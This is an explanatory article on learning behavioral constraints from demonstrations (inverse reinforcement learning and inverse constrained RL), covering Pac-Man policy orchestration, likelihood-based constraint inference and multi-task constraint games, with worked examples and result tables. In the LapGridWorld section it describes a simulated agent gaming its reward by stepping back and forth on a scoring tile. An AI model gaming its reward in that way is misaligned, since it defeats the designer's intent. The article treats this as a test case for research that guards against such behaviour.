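# Inferring behavioral constraints from demonstrations and combining them with reward-seeking policies

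## What it means to infer constraints and to switch between policies

In one version of the arcade game Pac-Man, eating a ghost earns 200 points, but a learning agent studies games in which the players don't eat ghosts. The agent has to infer from these games that eating ghosts is forbidden, while still trying to get a high score.

In machine learning, an agent can infer behavioral constraints from demonstrations by watching others perform a task and working out a limit that nobody wrote down. It then pursues its own task within that limit. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues applied this approach to Pac-Man in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018). Their agent has two policies, or ways of playing, one for scoring points and one for following the rule, and a component that switches between them. The vocabulary comes from reinforcement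 learning, the study of how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect reward.

### Rewards, costs and budgets

Researchers in reinforcement learning describe a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (in Pac-Man, the positions of the player, the ghosts and the remaining dots), a set of actions (the moves), a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each step. The task reward is the score that the environment gives for doing the task, leaving aside any constraints. A policy, written π, assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to each state.

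The agent's aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, and later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks a reward once more for each step of delay, so the quantity to maximize is

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and E stands for the average over everything that chance may do. At γ = 0.9, ten points three steps from now are worth 7.29 points today. The expected discounted total from some state onward is the value of that state under the policy.

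Nothing so far stops the agent from eating ghosts. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second account beside the score. In the form that Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use, each step also has a cost c, never negative, and the agent must

maximize E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] while keeping E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε

where ε is a budget. (Their version also pays the policy a bonus for randomness, which helps when modelling people who do not always choose the best action.)

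Suppose eating a ghost costs 1 and everything else costs 0. With a budget of zero, the average cost stays within the limit only if the policy never eats a ghost, because no negative cost exists to cancel a positive one. This is a hard constraint, which the agent must never violate. Strictly, Liu and colleagues define a hard constraint as one whose budget equals the lowest cost that any run can achieve, which earlier work commonly sets to zero. A larger budget gives a soft constraint, which may sometimes be worth violating despite the cost. Ignoring discounting, a budget of 0.1 allows one ghost in every ten games. Because the limit applies only to the average, it also allows four ghosts in one game out of forty and none in the rest.

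For any fixed task, some penalty per unit of cost (a Lagrange multiplier) makes maximizing reward minus the total penalty lead to the same optimum as maximizing reward within the budget. But the right penalty depends on the task, and this dependence distinguishes the two ways of learning from demonstrations.

### Inferring a reward from behavior

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions by someone who respects the constraint. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses such records to infer a reward function that would explain them. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) found that a great many reward functions fit the same behavior, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior because it makes all policies equally good. To choose among the candidates, they preferred the reward that most sharply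 separates the observed policy from worse ones. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out conditions that remove the ambiguity, such as observing behavior under the same reward in sufficiently different environments.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to live with the ambiguity. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, measurable properties of a state that the designer lists in advance:

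R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The designer knows the features φ but not the weights w. The feature totals of a policy π, written μ(π), are the discounted sums of each feature over time, averaged over runs, and the policy's expected reward is w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature totals therefore earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. This means a learner that matches the demonstrator's totals does as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, even if it never learns the weights.

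The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for the weights under which the demonstrator outscores it by the widest margin. It trains the best policy for those weights and adds that policy to a list. Then it looks for weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy on the list, and repeats the process until the margin is negligible.

A small invented example shows how this procedure produces a prohibition. The demonstrator's games average 50 dots and no ghosts, while the learner's first policy averages 50 dots and 3 ghosts. If the weight vector has length at most 1 and discounting is ignored, the widest margin comes from a weight of 0 on dots and −1 on ghosts. A policy trained on those weights avoids ghosts but has no reason to eat dots, and in this example it eats 5. The weights that best separate the demonstrator from both policies are now about +0.07 per dot and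 −1 per ghost, so eating one ghost cancels the reward from fifteen dots. A policy trained on these weights eats all 50 dots and no ghosts, which matches the demonstrator, and the search stops.

The learner has picked up the rule, but the ratio of fifteen depends on which policies the search happened to try, and a ratio of a hundred would produce the same play. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the true reward and that their guarantee covers only performance. That is enough for imitation, but much less useful for finding out how strongly the demonstrator objected to eating ghosts.

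The guarantee also depends on the feature list. If the features can't fully express the true reward, the learner falls short of the demonstrator in proportion to the largest gap between the true reward and what the features can express. For example, if a system has no feature for ghosts, a rule about ghosts is entirely part of that gap.

### Inferring only the constraint

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) takes the reward as known and tries to recover the constraint that an expert satisfies while maximizing it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) contrasts this approach, which it calls inverse constraint learning, with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which tries to recover the reward behind an expert's unconstrained behavior.

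Liu and colleagues explain that the reward is fixed because many combinations of reward and constraint account equally well for the same demonstrations. If neither is fixed, a player who avoids ghosts may be obeying a rule or may just dislike the points. Once the reward is fixed, passing up 200 points is evidence of a constraint, because an unconstrained maximizer would have taken them. A demonstrator who stays out of an empty corner gives no evidence about whether the corner is forbidden, because entering it would have earned nothing. ICRL algorithms use the forgone reward by alternating between training the best policy under the constraint found so far and forbidding what that policy does and the demonstrators do not.

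A prohibition and a sufficiently large penalty produce the same behavior on the task where they were learned, but not necessarily on a new task. Liu and colleagues give a small example. A shortcut through a certain state earns 10, a longer route around it earns 9, and the demonstrators always take the longer route. ICRL would conclude that the state is forbidden. IRL could instead attach a penalty to the state, and any penalty above 1 explains the demonstrators' choice. With a penalty of 1.5, the shortcut is worth 8.5, so the agent takes the longer route. If the longer route earns only 8 in a new task, the agent with the penalty takes the shortcut, which is still worth 8.5, while the agent with the prohibition takes the longer route.

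The agent with the prohibition has understood the demonstrators correctly if they were obeying a hard constraint. But if they were weighing the shortcut against the detour, they too might have taken the shortcut once the detour meant giving up enough reward, and the agent with the prohibition has misinterpreted them. Demonstrations from the first task alone cannot settle which explanation is right, because both predict the same behavior there. Using ICRL in this hard form assumes that the demonstrators were obeying a constraint, and using a penalty assumes that they were making a tradeoff.

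Liu and colleagues doubt that running IRL and then converting the resulting penalty into a constraint would save any work. Separating the constraint from the combined reward requires the right weight on the cost, and finding that weight amounts to solving the original constrained problem.

By this standard, the Pac-Man experiment counts as IRL. Noothigattu and colleagues infer a reward function from the ghost-avoiding games, including weights for eating dots and for winning. The resulting "constraint" is a heavy negative weight on eating ghosts, which enough reward from other sources could still outweigh.

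### Why learn a rule from examples

The rule "do not eat ghosts" is simple enough to write down without machine learning. It stands in for harder rules in a demonstration, and its simplicity makes the outcome easy to measure by counting the ghosts eaten. The practical reason to learn from examples is that people follow some rules they cannot state.

Driving is the standard example. Abbeel and Ng note that a driver balances keeping a safe following distance, staying clear of pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, and perhaps a mild preference for the middle lane, among other things. They say they can drive competently but could not confidently specify how much weight each factor should get. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging onto a highway, where the acceptable gap between cars shrinks in slow, dense traffic and grows at high speed in bad weather. A fixed minimum gap in meters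 would be too large in the first setting and too small in the second.

A second motive comes from machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral considerations into machines' decisions. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) observe that engineers do well with well-specified tasks, but that moral behavior has no clear specification, partly because people disagree about it. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) had already compared "top-down" and "bottom-up" approaches. Top-down designers program the machine to follow an ethical theory or a set of rules, while bottom-up designers let acceptable behavior emerge from learning or adjustment. Wallach (2007) traces the inspiration for bottom-up work to evolution, developmental psychology, theories of learning and engineers' ordinary fine-tuning.

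Noothigattu and colleagues adopt the term "bottom-up" but narrow it to mean teaching a machine right and wrong by example, a usage that has since become common. In *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) place IRL at the fully inferred end of a scale from imposed to inferred morality, together with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgments of its output. They think too few researchers work in the middle of that scale, and they argue for combining explicit moral objectives with learned ones.

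Examples record what people did, so an agent that infers constraints only from examples has no independent standard for telling a norm from a habit or a mistake. Disagreement makes moral rules hard to write down, and it remains when people demonstrate them instead. Noothigattu and colleagues expect real demonstrations to come from users with different ideas of acceptable behavior, and they leave how to use those differences to future research.

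### Why keep a second policy

Noothigattu and colleagues use IRL to infer a reward from the ghost-avoiding games, then train on that reward to get a policy that avoids ghosts, called the constraint policy, π_C. They also train a reward policy, π_R, on the task reward alone. At each step, an orchestrator receives a few features of the current state, called the context, and picks which of the two policies acts. The user sets a weight λ between 0 and 1 that determines how much the inferred constraint counts relative to the task reward.

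The 2018 paper and a shorter version, *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), give two reasons for switching between policies instead of always using π_C, the safer of the two. First, people who can show what to avoid may be poor at the task, and they make mistakes, so IRL on their games may capture the prohibition well but the scoring poorly. Second, an agent that learns when to use each policy might find combinations that no demonstrator thought of, and so obey the rule while outscoring everyone it learned from.

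The remaining argument is that demonstrations will not cover every situation, because some are dangerous or hard to model and others are too dull to be worth recording. In those situations, the authors suggest, the agent can learn what to do by trial and error. But the agent also has no direct evidence about the rule there, and π_R was trained without the rule. Giving control to π_R is therefore safe only if the orchestrator can recognize a coming violation from a penalty learned elsewhere. That is easy in Pac-Man, where eating a ghost is the same event everywhere in the maze. On a highway, knowing what gap is acceptable on a dry road may help little on ice.

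Poor play and thin coverage are reasons to bring the task reward back in, but they don't by themselves justify using two policies. One could instead add the inferred reward to the task reward and train a single policy on the sum, an alternative that Noothigattu and colleagues describe. They prefer to combine policies because it is more interpretable, since an observer can see which policy is in control at every step. They concede that the policies themselves may be opaque, so the observer may know that π_R chose a move without knowing why.

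Switching at every step also differs from the policy mixing that Abbeel and Ng use, where a coin toss at the start of a run picks one policy to keep control to the end. The feature totals of such a mixture are exactly the weighted average of its policies' totals, so if one policy eats four ghosts per game and the other none, a fair coin gives an average of two. An orchestrator that changes policy in the middle of a game can reach states that neither policy would reach alone, so the averaging formula no longer applies. This lets the Pac-Man agent take most of its points from one policy and its restraint from the other. Someone who has tested π_R and π_C separately therefore still has to test them together.

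## Inferring prohibitions when the task reward is known

When a demonstrator passes up reward, that is evidence of a prohibition, as with the ghosts that the Pac-Man players leave uneaten. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a cartoon of two bridges. An agent is rewarded for reaching its goal quickly, and the lower bridge is quicker. In the real world a lion sits on the lower bridge, but the agent's training simulator has no lion. The expert takes the upper bridge, which would be a mistake if only the reward mattered. An agent that assumes the expert had a reason will conclude that the lower bridge is off limits, though it won't learn why.

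The constraints inferred this way include anything that restricts the demonstrator's behavior, whether or not it is a rule. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a generic car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h because of the speed limit, or 4 m/s² because of its engine. Their method represents both limits as state-action pairs that never occur.

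In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) sample trajectories that obey all the known constraints and earn more reward than the demonstrator did. Each of these must break some unknown constraint, or a competent demonstrator would have taken it. They then search for a set of unsafe states that every such trajectory enters and no demonstration does. Usually many sets fit, and the designer can score them to choose one. Scobee and Sastry point out that the procedure doesn't specify which score to use, and they propose one based on probability.

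### How much a prohibition explains

Scobee and Sastry start from a model of imperfect decision-makers that Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, called maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. A trajectory ξ, meaning one complete run of states and actions, becomes exponentially likelier the more reward R(ξ) it earns:

P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z

The normalizer Z is the sum of e^R over all possible trajectories, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under this model, a trajectory with one more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The demonstrator usually but not always gets a high reward.

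Forbidding a set C of state-action pairs removes every trajectory that touches C from the sum. The normalizer shrinks to Z(C), and the remaining trajectories become more probable. If N demonstrations are independent and none of them touches C, the probability of seeing all of them is

P(demonstrations | C) = e^R(ξ₁) × … × e^R(ξ_N) / Z(C)^N

If any demonstration touches C, the demonstrations have probability zero. Scobee and Sastry treat all candidate prohibitions as equally plausible beforehand, so by Bayes' rule the most probable prohibition is the one that makes the demonstrations most likely. The demonstrations' rewards don't depend on C, so only shrinking Z(C) can raise the likelihood. This means forbidding what an unconstrained agent would most probably have done but the demonstrators never did.

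In an invented example, three routes, A, B and C, lead to a goal and earn rewards of −2, −4 and −6. Ten demonstrators all take route B.

| Forbidden | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Likelihood of the ten demonstrations, relative to no ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 | about 570 million |
| C | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0 | about 1.2 |
| A and C | 0 | 1 | 0 | about 2 billion |

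With nothing forbidden, an agent takes route B with probability 0.117, so ten agents would almost never all take it. Forbidding route A raises the probability to 0.881 and makes ten choices of route B about 570 million times more likely. Forbidding route C barely changes the likelihood, because agents would rarely have taken it anyway.

The figure of 570 million depends on how carefully the model assumes the demonstrators choose. If the three rewards were −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6, the same ten choices would make the ban on A only about 170 times more likely, because the model assumes people choose less carefully when the differences are small. The general form of the model has a separate parameter for how carefully people choose, which ranges from random behavior to perfect optimization. Scobee and Sastry include it in the reward, so a designer who sets the scale of the reward also decides how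 strongly a forgone point counts as evidence of a ban.

A single demonstration that breaks a prohibition is enough to prevent us from inferring that prohibition. If nine demonstrators take route B and one takes route A, the data have zero likelihood under a ban on A. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so rules that people occasionally break require the soft constraints described in the next section.

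### Adding one prohibition at a time

The last row of the table shows a problem with pure likelihood. Forbidding everything the demonstrators didn't do always gives the best fit. Scobee and Sastry therefore allow only simple candidates, each of which forbids a single state, a single action or a single feature (such as a kind of terrain), and they add these one at a time:

1. Compute how an agent would behave under the constraints found so far, and for each candidate, the fraction of its trajectories that would touch the candidate at least once.
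2. Discard every candidate that some demonstration touches.
3. Add the remaining candidate with the largest fraction, and close off any state that now leads only to forbidden moves.
4. Repeat until a new prohibition no longer improves the fit by more than a set threshold.

Step 1 needed a new calculation because the standard algorithm for this model counts every time an agent touches a feature, so an agent that lingers on one tile would count many times. Scobee and Sastry count each trajectory at most once per feature.

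Picking the best candidate at each step does not always give the best combination, but after i steps the chosen prohibitions rule out at least a fraction 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best set of i would rule out. This bound is 100% after one step, 75% after two and about 70% after three, and it never falls below 63%.

The threshold in step 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the observed distribution of trajectories is from the one the model predicts. In the three-route example, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of route B. It falls from 2.14 with nothing forbidden to 0.13 with A forbidden, and to 0 with both A and C forbidden. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 in their experiments. With that threshold, the algorithm would also forbid route C, because 0.13 is above 0.1. Yet if route C were allowed,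 ten demonstrators would still all avoid it by chance 28% of the time.

They chose the KL divergence because it doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. I think this is a weakness as well as a strength, because the strength of the evidence does depend on that number. If a hundred demonstrators had all taken route B, the chance of them all avoiding route C if it were allowed would be about three in a million, but the improvement in fit would still be 0.13. A threshold that suits a hundred demonstrations may therefore be too loose for ten.

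Scobee and Sastry tested the procedure on a 9-by-9 grid. An agent moves from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, in any of eight directions, and loses reward for the distance it travels. The true environment forbids certain states, actions and features. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm correctly identified a forbidden feature, then a forbidden action, then a forbidden state. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never do anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints fit the data closely, but many were false.

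They also divided a floor into cells one foot square and recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on it. They had no reward function for walking, so they used IRL to infer one based on distance from people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The algorithm then found the obstacle in the middle of the floor, but marked only some of its cells, enough to make walking through the others unlikely. It also wrongly marked three cells elsewhere. The test was small, but the demonstrators were people and the reward came from data, which is rare in this literature.

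### Replacing the list with a neural network

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm needs a finite list of states and actions and a known transition function, which are not available for a simulated robot. For example, the state of the four-legged Ant, a standard test robot, consists of 113 continuous numbers, and a learning algorithm is rarely given its equations of motion. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of prohibitions with a feasibility function, ζ(s, a), a neural network that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each state and action. Values near 1 mean allowed and values near 0 mean forbidden. The feasibility of a whole trajectory is the product of the values at its steps, so one forbidden step makes it close to zero.

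They substitute this product for the yes-or-no test in the likelihood and train the network to make the demonstrations as likely as possible. The gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters, turns out to be a difference of two averages:

gradient = average over demonstrations of ∇ log ζ(ξ) − average over the agent's own runs of ∇ log ζ(ξ)

The agent's runs come from a policy that maximizes the task reward under the current constraint. Training therefore raises ζ where the demonstrators go and lowers it where this policy goes, and the two terms cancel once both go to the same places. In the three-route example, where each route can have its own ζ, the first update lowers ζ for route A with a weight of 0.87 and for route C with a weight of 0.016, because those are the fractions of runs that would use them. The network therefore first learns the prohibition that most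 affects the policy.

But once route A is closed, 12% of runs use route C, and the update starts to push route C down too. The neural version also tends to forbid whatever the demonstrators didn't do. To counter this, Anwar and colleagues add a term to the objective that rewards the network for outputs close to 1, so that it explains the demonstrations with as few prohibitions as possible.

As is usual in ICRL, training alternates between an inner step that trains the policy under the current ζ and an outer step that updates ζ. The inner step is a full reinforcement learning problem and takes most of the time. To avoid repeating it for every small change to ζ, Anwar and colleagues reuse runs from an older policy and reweight each step by the ratio of the new ζ to the old one. The reweighting becomes unreliable when the old and new policies differ too much, so they stop updating ζ when an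 estimate of the difference passes a limit. Removing either the reweighting or the stopping rule hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot.

### The multiplier in the inner step

The inner step maximizes reward within a cost budget, and the Lagrange-multiplier method does this by searching for the right penalty, or price, ν, per unit of cost. It alternates between two updates:

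1. Train a policy on the reward r − νc.
2. Change the price to ν + η × (the policy's cost − the budget), or to zero if the result is negative.

Here η is a step size. When the policy overspends, the price rises, and when it underspends, the price falls.

Suppose that route A has a cost of 1, the budget is 0 and the step size η is 0.6. The Lagrange multiplier starts at 0, so the policy takes route A and the multiplier rises to 0.6. Route A is now worth −2.6, still better than route B's −4. The multiplier rises to 1.2, then 1.8, then 2.4. Route A is then worth −4.4, so the policy switches to route B. The policy's cost is now 0, which equals the budget, so the multiplier stays at 2.4 and the policy keeps taking route B.

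With a budget of 0.1, the method instead alternates between the two routes. While the policy is on route B, its cost is 0.1 under budget each round, so the price falls by 0.06 a round until it drops below 2. The policy then takes route A for one round, exceeds the budget, and pushes the price back up. This cycle repeats every ten rounds, so the average cost equals the budget even though no single policy has that cost. For this reason, the textbook algorithm returns a random mixture of all the policies it has trained. In practice, researchers usually want one policy, and a swinging price produces one that breaks the constraint at some moments and is needlessly cautious at others. A common remedy is to make the price also respond to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing, which damps the swings.

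Anwar and colleagues define the cost of a trajectory as 1 − ζ. They treat constraints as hard, which would call for a budget of zero, but their network's outputs never quite reach 1, so every trajectory has some cost and no policy could meet that budget. They use a very small budget instead. Their derivation also calls for a bonus for randomness in the policy, which produces the exponential model, but their listed settings have this bonus at zero in every environment. Their trained policies therefore need not follow the model that justifies the gradient, and the experiments are better evidence that the procedure works than that the theory explains why it works.

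Those experiments test whether the agent learns to keep a rule that the simulator doesn't contain. One environment, LapGridWorld, tests for reward hacking, where an agent scores well by doing something the designer didn't intend. The agent should travel clockwise around a track and earns 3 each time it moves onto a tile with a dollar sign. An agent trained on this reward alone steps back and forth at one tile and outscores the expert. When trained with the method on a single demonstration of 200 steps, the agent learned to go around the track as the expert does.

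The other two environments use the HalfCheetah and Ant robots, which earn reward for covering distance in any direction and can move backward more easily than forward. The true environment forbids positions more than 3 units behind the start. Anwar and colleagues gave the algorithm 10 demonstrations for HalfCheetah and 45 for Ant, and averaged the results over ten training runs. The learned policies matched the expert's reward and obeyed the constraint, as did those from a baseline adapted from imitation learning. In that baseline, a classifier learns to distinguish the agent's behavior from the expert's, and the agent receives a penalty for behavior the classifier classifies as unlike the expert's. A simpler classifier, which compared the demonstrations only with the behavior of an unconstrained agent, did much worse.

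The results on these tasks therefore don't distinguish the method from a good imitator. Anwar and colleagues found a difference when they applied the constraint learned on Ant to two new agents: an Ant with two legs disabled, and a point-shaped robot rewarded for moving in a circle. Agents trained under the method's constraint reached the expert's level. Agents trained under either baseline's constraint never broke the rule, but they earned less reward than an agent that ignored it, even though an episode ends at the first violation. The baselines' constraints forbade too much, which isn't apparent when the agent only repeats the expert's task.

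### A game over several tasks

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe the same alternation as a game between two players. A policy player looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward within the current constraint. A constraint player then looks for the constraint that makes this policy look worst in comparison with the expert. Write J(π, f) for the total of f that policy π collects in a run, on average, and π_E for the expert's policy. For a single task the game is

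max over c, max over ν ≥ 0, min over π of J(π_E, r − νc) − J(π, r − νc)

The inner part is the constrained problem from the last few paragraphs, with the budget set to the expert's cost under the current constraint c. In the outer part, the constraint player picks the c that maximizes the difference between the cost of the learner's policies so far and the expert's cost, minus a term that keeps c from changing sharply between rounds.

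If the game reaches a point where the learner violates no candidate constraint more than the expert does, and the true constraint is among the candidates, then the learner is at least as safe as the expert under the true constraint, even if nobody has identified it. Kim and colleagues prove a version of this that allows for imperfect play. At least one of the constraints produced during the game yields a policy that earns at least the expert's reward, and its excess violation of the true constraint shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows. The expert must be safe but doesn't have to be the best possible safe policy.

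This guarantee covers one task, and a constraint that forbids everything the expert didn't do can satisfy it. Such a constraint would be of little use for any other task. Kim and colleagues' remedy is to learn from several tasks with different rewards and one shared constraint, as when a kitchen robot must not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The game becomes

max over c, min over π¹ … πᴷ, max over ν¹ … νᴷ of Σᵢ [ J(π_Eⁱ, rⁱ − νⁱc) − J(πⁱ, rⁱ − νⁱc) ]

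There are now K policy players, one per task, and each solves its own constrained problem with a budget of zero. The single constraint player pools their data and may choose only constraints that every task's expert satisfies.

The three routes show why the pooling helps. Suppose they also serve a second destination, for which A, B and C earn −3, −7 and −4, and that the demonstrators there take route C. Their choice rules out a ban on C, which the first task could not do, and the first task's demonstrators already rule out a ban on B. Only a ban on A is left, and it explains why the demonstrators in both tasks did not take the best route. Each task has its own multiplier because the penalty needed to keep the agent off route A differs between tasks. A penalty of just over 2 is enough in the first, and just over 1 is enough in the second.

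Kim and colleagues show that diverse tasks can in principle identify the constraint exactly, but that this takes as many distinct experts as there are state-action pairs, all of them optimal and all going right up to the constraint's limit. A grid of 100 cells with four moves would need 400 experts. They instead prove a weaker guarantee. If tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution and the learner has seen enough of them, then on average over new tasks the learner will be nearly as safe and nearly as successful as the expert. The number of tasks their proof requires grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints and with the square of the length of a run.

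### What the multi-task experiments found

Kim and colleagues first ran two single-task tests on the Ant robot. One limited its speed to 0.75, and the other set a slanted boundary on its position. Each expert was a policy trained with the true constraint, and the learner was trained on 20 of its trajectories. For comparison, they adapted the method of Chou and colleagues. Results are averaged over three training runs, and the last two columns give the learner's total minus the expert's.

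| Constraint | Method | Error in the learned constraint | Reward against expert | Cost against expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Kim and colleagues, round 1 | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Position | Kim and colleagues, round 10 | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Position | Chou and colleagues, adapted | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
| Velocity | Kim and colleagues, round 1 | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Velocity | Kim and colleagues, round 10 | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
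| Velocity | Chou and colleagues, adapted | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

By the tenth round, the game had recovered both constraints almost exactly, and the learner got more reward than the expert. On the velocity task, it also violated the constraint slightly more than the expert did. The near-zero errors are partly due to the setup. Kim and colleagues restricted the learned constraint to a linear function of velocity in one test and of position in the other, so the learner only had to estimate its parameters. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, the game no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the learner still outperformed the noisy expert and was just as safe.

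The comparison with Chou and colleagues is less informative than it appears in the table. Their original method samples whole trajectories, which Kim and colleagues judged infeasible for runs of more than 1,000 steps in a 30-dimensional state space. Kim and colleagues searched over policies instead and replaced the original integer program with a regression. The table shows that repeating the inference over many rounds beats doing it once, but it gives little evidence of how the original method performs on the smaller problems it was built for.

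The main experiment uses a maze. Kim and colleagues made the walls permeable, at a cost of 1 for each step spent inside one, and hid this cost from the learner. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal cell in the rightmost column and two starting points. A constraint learned from one task contained walls that don't exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Averaging ten separately trained constraints, or taking their maximum, didn't produce a usable map either. A single network trained on the data from all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze. The learner matched the experts' reward and violations after one round, long before the map was accurate, so its good behavior didn't show that it had learned the rule correctly. The section on reusing constraints discusses what the game recovers in general.

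Kim and colleagues implement a simpler version of the theoretical game. The constraint player is a network trained by regression to output 1 for states the learner visits and −1 for states the expert visits. They weight all data equally instead of using the multipliers that the theory calls for. Early in training, when the constraint is nearly arbitrary, the expert's cost can be so low that no policy can match it, so they start with a looser budget and tighten it as training goes on.

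### The method since then

Later work keeps this alternation but changes other parts of the method. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) frames it as a two-level optimization that runs until the policy matches the expert, aiming to find the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same two steps and lets the user choose the level of confidence that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses Kim and colleagues' multi-task game, with a classifier as the constraint player, to learn a function that a controller can use to keep a robot out of unsafe states.

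The survey by Liu and colleagues describes several changes that address weaknesses in the original methods. The exponential model of whole trajectories is exact only when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes depend on chance, it treats a lucky outcome as if the agent had chosen it. In 2021, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry replaced it with a model of each decision given only what the agent knows at that moment. The expert and the learner also often pass through the same safe states, so the update marks those states as both allowed and forbidden. In 2024, Peng and Billard proposed first identifying the states that are reliably infeasible and training the classifier on those. Other versions learn from a fixed dataset without further interaction, which matters where a practice run could hurt someone, but Liu and colleagues report that the performance of these versions is unstable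 and sensitive to the settings. Most tests still take place in simulation.

Recent work keeps the basic assumptions. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) takes the same exponential model as background. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, also assume that the agent can observe the task reward but not the costs. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, scores each action by combining its expected reward with an estimate of how safe the state is. It accepts some potentially unsafe steps when the reward is high enough, rather than seeking the most cautious policy that fits the demonstrations.

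## Inferring penalties for rules that may sometimes be broken

A driver who keeps to the speed limit every day may still break it on the way to a hospital. If the record includes that trip, a method that infers only prohibitions will infer no ban on speeding. If someone removes the trip as an outlier, the method will infer a ban that would have held the driver to the limit in the emergency too. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, start from this kind of case and instead infer a penalty, the number of points lost for each violation.

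Suppose speeding is worth 2 points of task reward on an ordinary day and 20 in an emergency. A driver obeys the limit on nine ordinary trips and speeds on one emergency trip. The ordinary trips show that the penalty for speeding is above 2, and the emergency trip shows that it is below 20. Without the emergency trip, the penalty could be anything above 2, including one so large that it amounts to a ban.

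### A known reward minus a learned penalty

Glazier and colleagues take the task reward as known and subtract a learned penalty from it:

reward under the rule = task reward − penalty

The penalty for each step is a weighted sum of that step's features. In the test grids, the features record which of 81 cells the agent is in, which of 8 moves it makes and which of 3 colors the cell has, so the method learns 92 weights. A rule can therefore apply to a place, an action or a kind of terrain.

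To fit the weights, they use maximum causal entropy, the decision-by-decision version of the exponential model from the previous section. For each feature, the update is

change in penalty weight ∝ how often the model's agent meets the feature − how often the demonstrators do

In the driving example, the model with no penalty expects speeding on about 8.9 of the ten trips. The driver sped on only one, so the penalty rises until the model also expects one, at about 12.1. But other penalties also fit well, since any value from 8 to 16 gives the driver's ten choices a probability of at least 97%. If speeding is worth 10 points on a new trip, a learner will speed with a penalty of 8 but not with a penalty of 16.

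The method also requires a task reward that distinguishes emergencies from ordinary trips. If the reward function gives speeding 2 points on every trip, the data no longer contain the reason for the violations. The fitted penalty is then about 4.2, and the model predicts that the driver speeds on one trip in ten, chosen at random. An agent that maximizes reward minus this penalty never speeds, because 2 is less than 4.2.

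Because the penalty is in the same units as the task reward, a designer can read its value and subtract it from the reward for another task. A follow-up paper, *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022), contrasts this with the Pac-Man system, which infers a whole reward function and so gives no separate constraint to reuse.

Sometimes a designer wants to know whether a rule exists, and not just its price. For this, Glazier and colleagues convert each penalty into a score between 0 and 1:

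ζ = sigmoid((penalty − σ) / σ)

The sigmoid function maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and σ is the typical spread of the rewards with and without the penalties. A penalty of σ scores 0.5, and one of 3σ scores 0.88. The score is better treated as a ranking than as a probability, which is what Glazier and colleagues call it, because a step with no penalty still scores 0.27.

### What the grid tests measured

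The main tests use random 9-by-9 grids. A straight move subtracts 4 points, a diagonal move subtracts about 5.7, and reaching the goal adds 10. Glazier and colleagues color six cells blue and six green, forbid six more, and set every true penalty to 50. Actions fail 10% of the time and produce a random move. They draw ten sets of 100 demonstrations.

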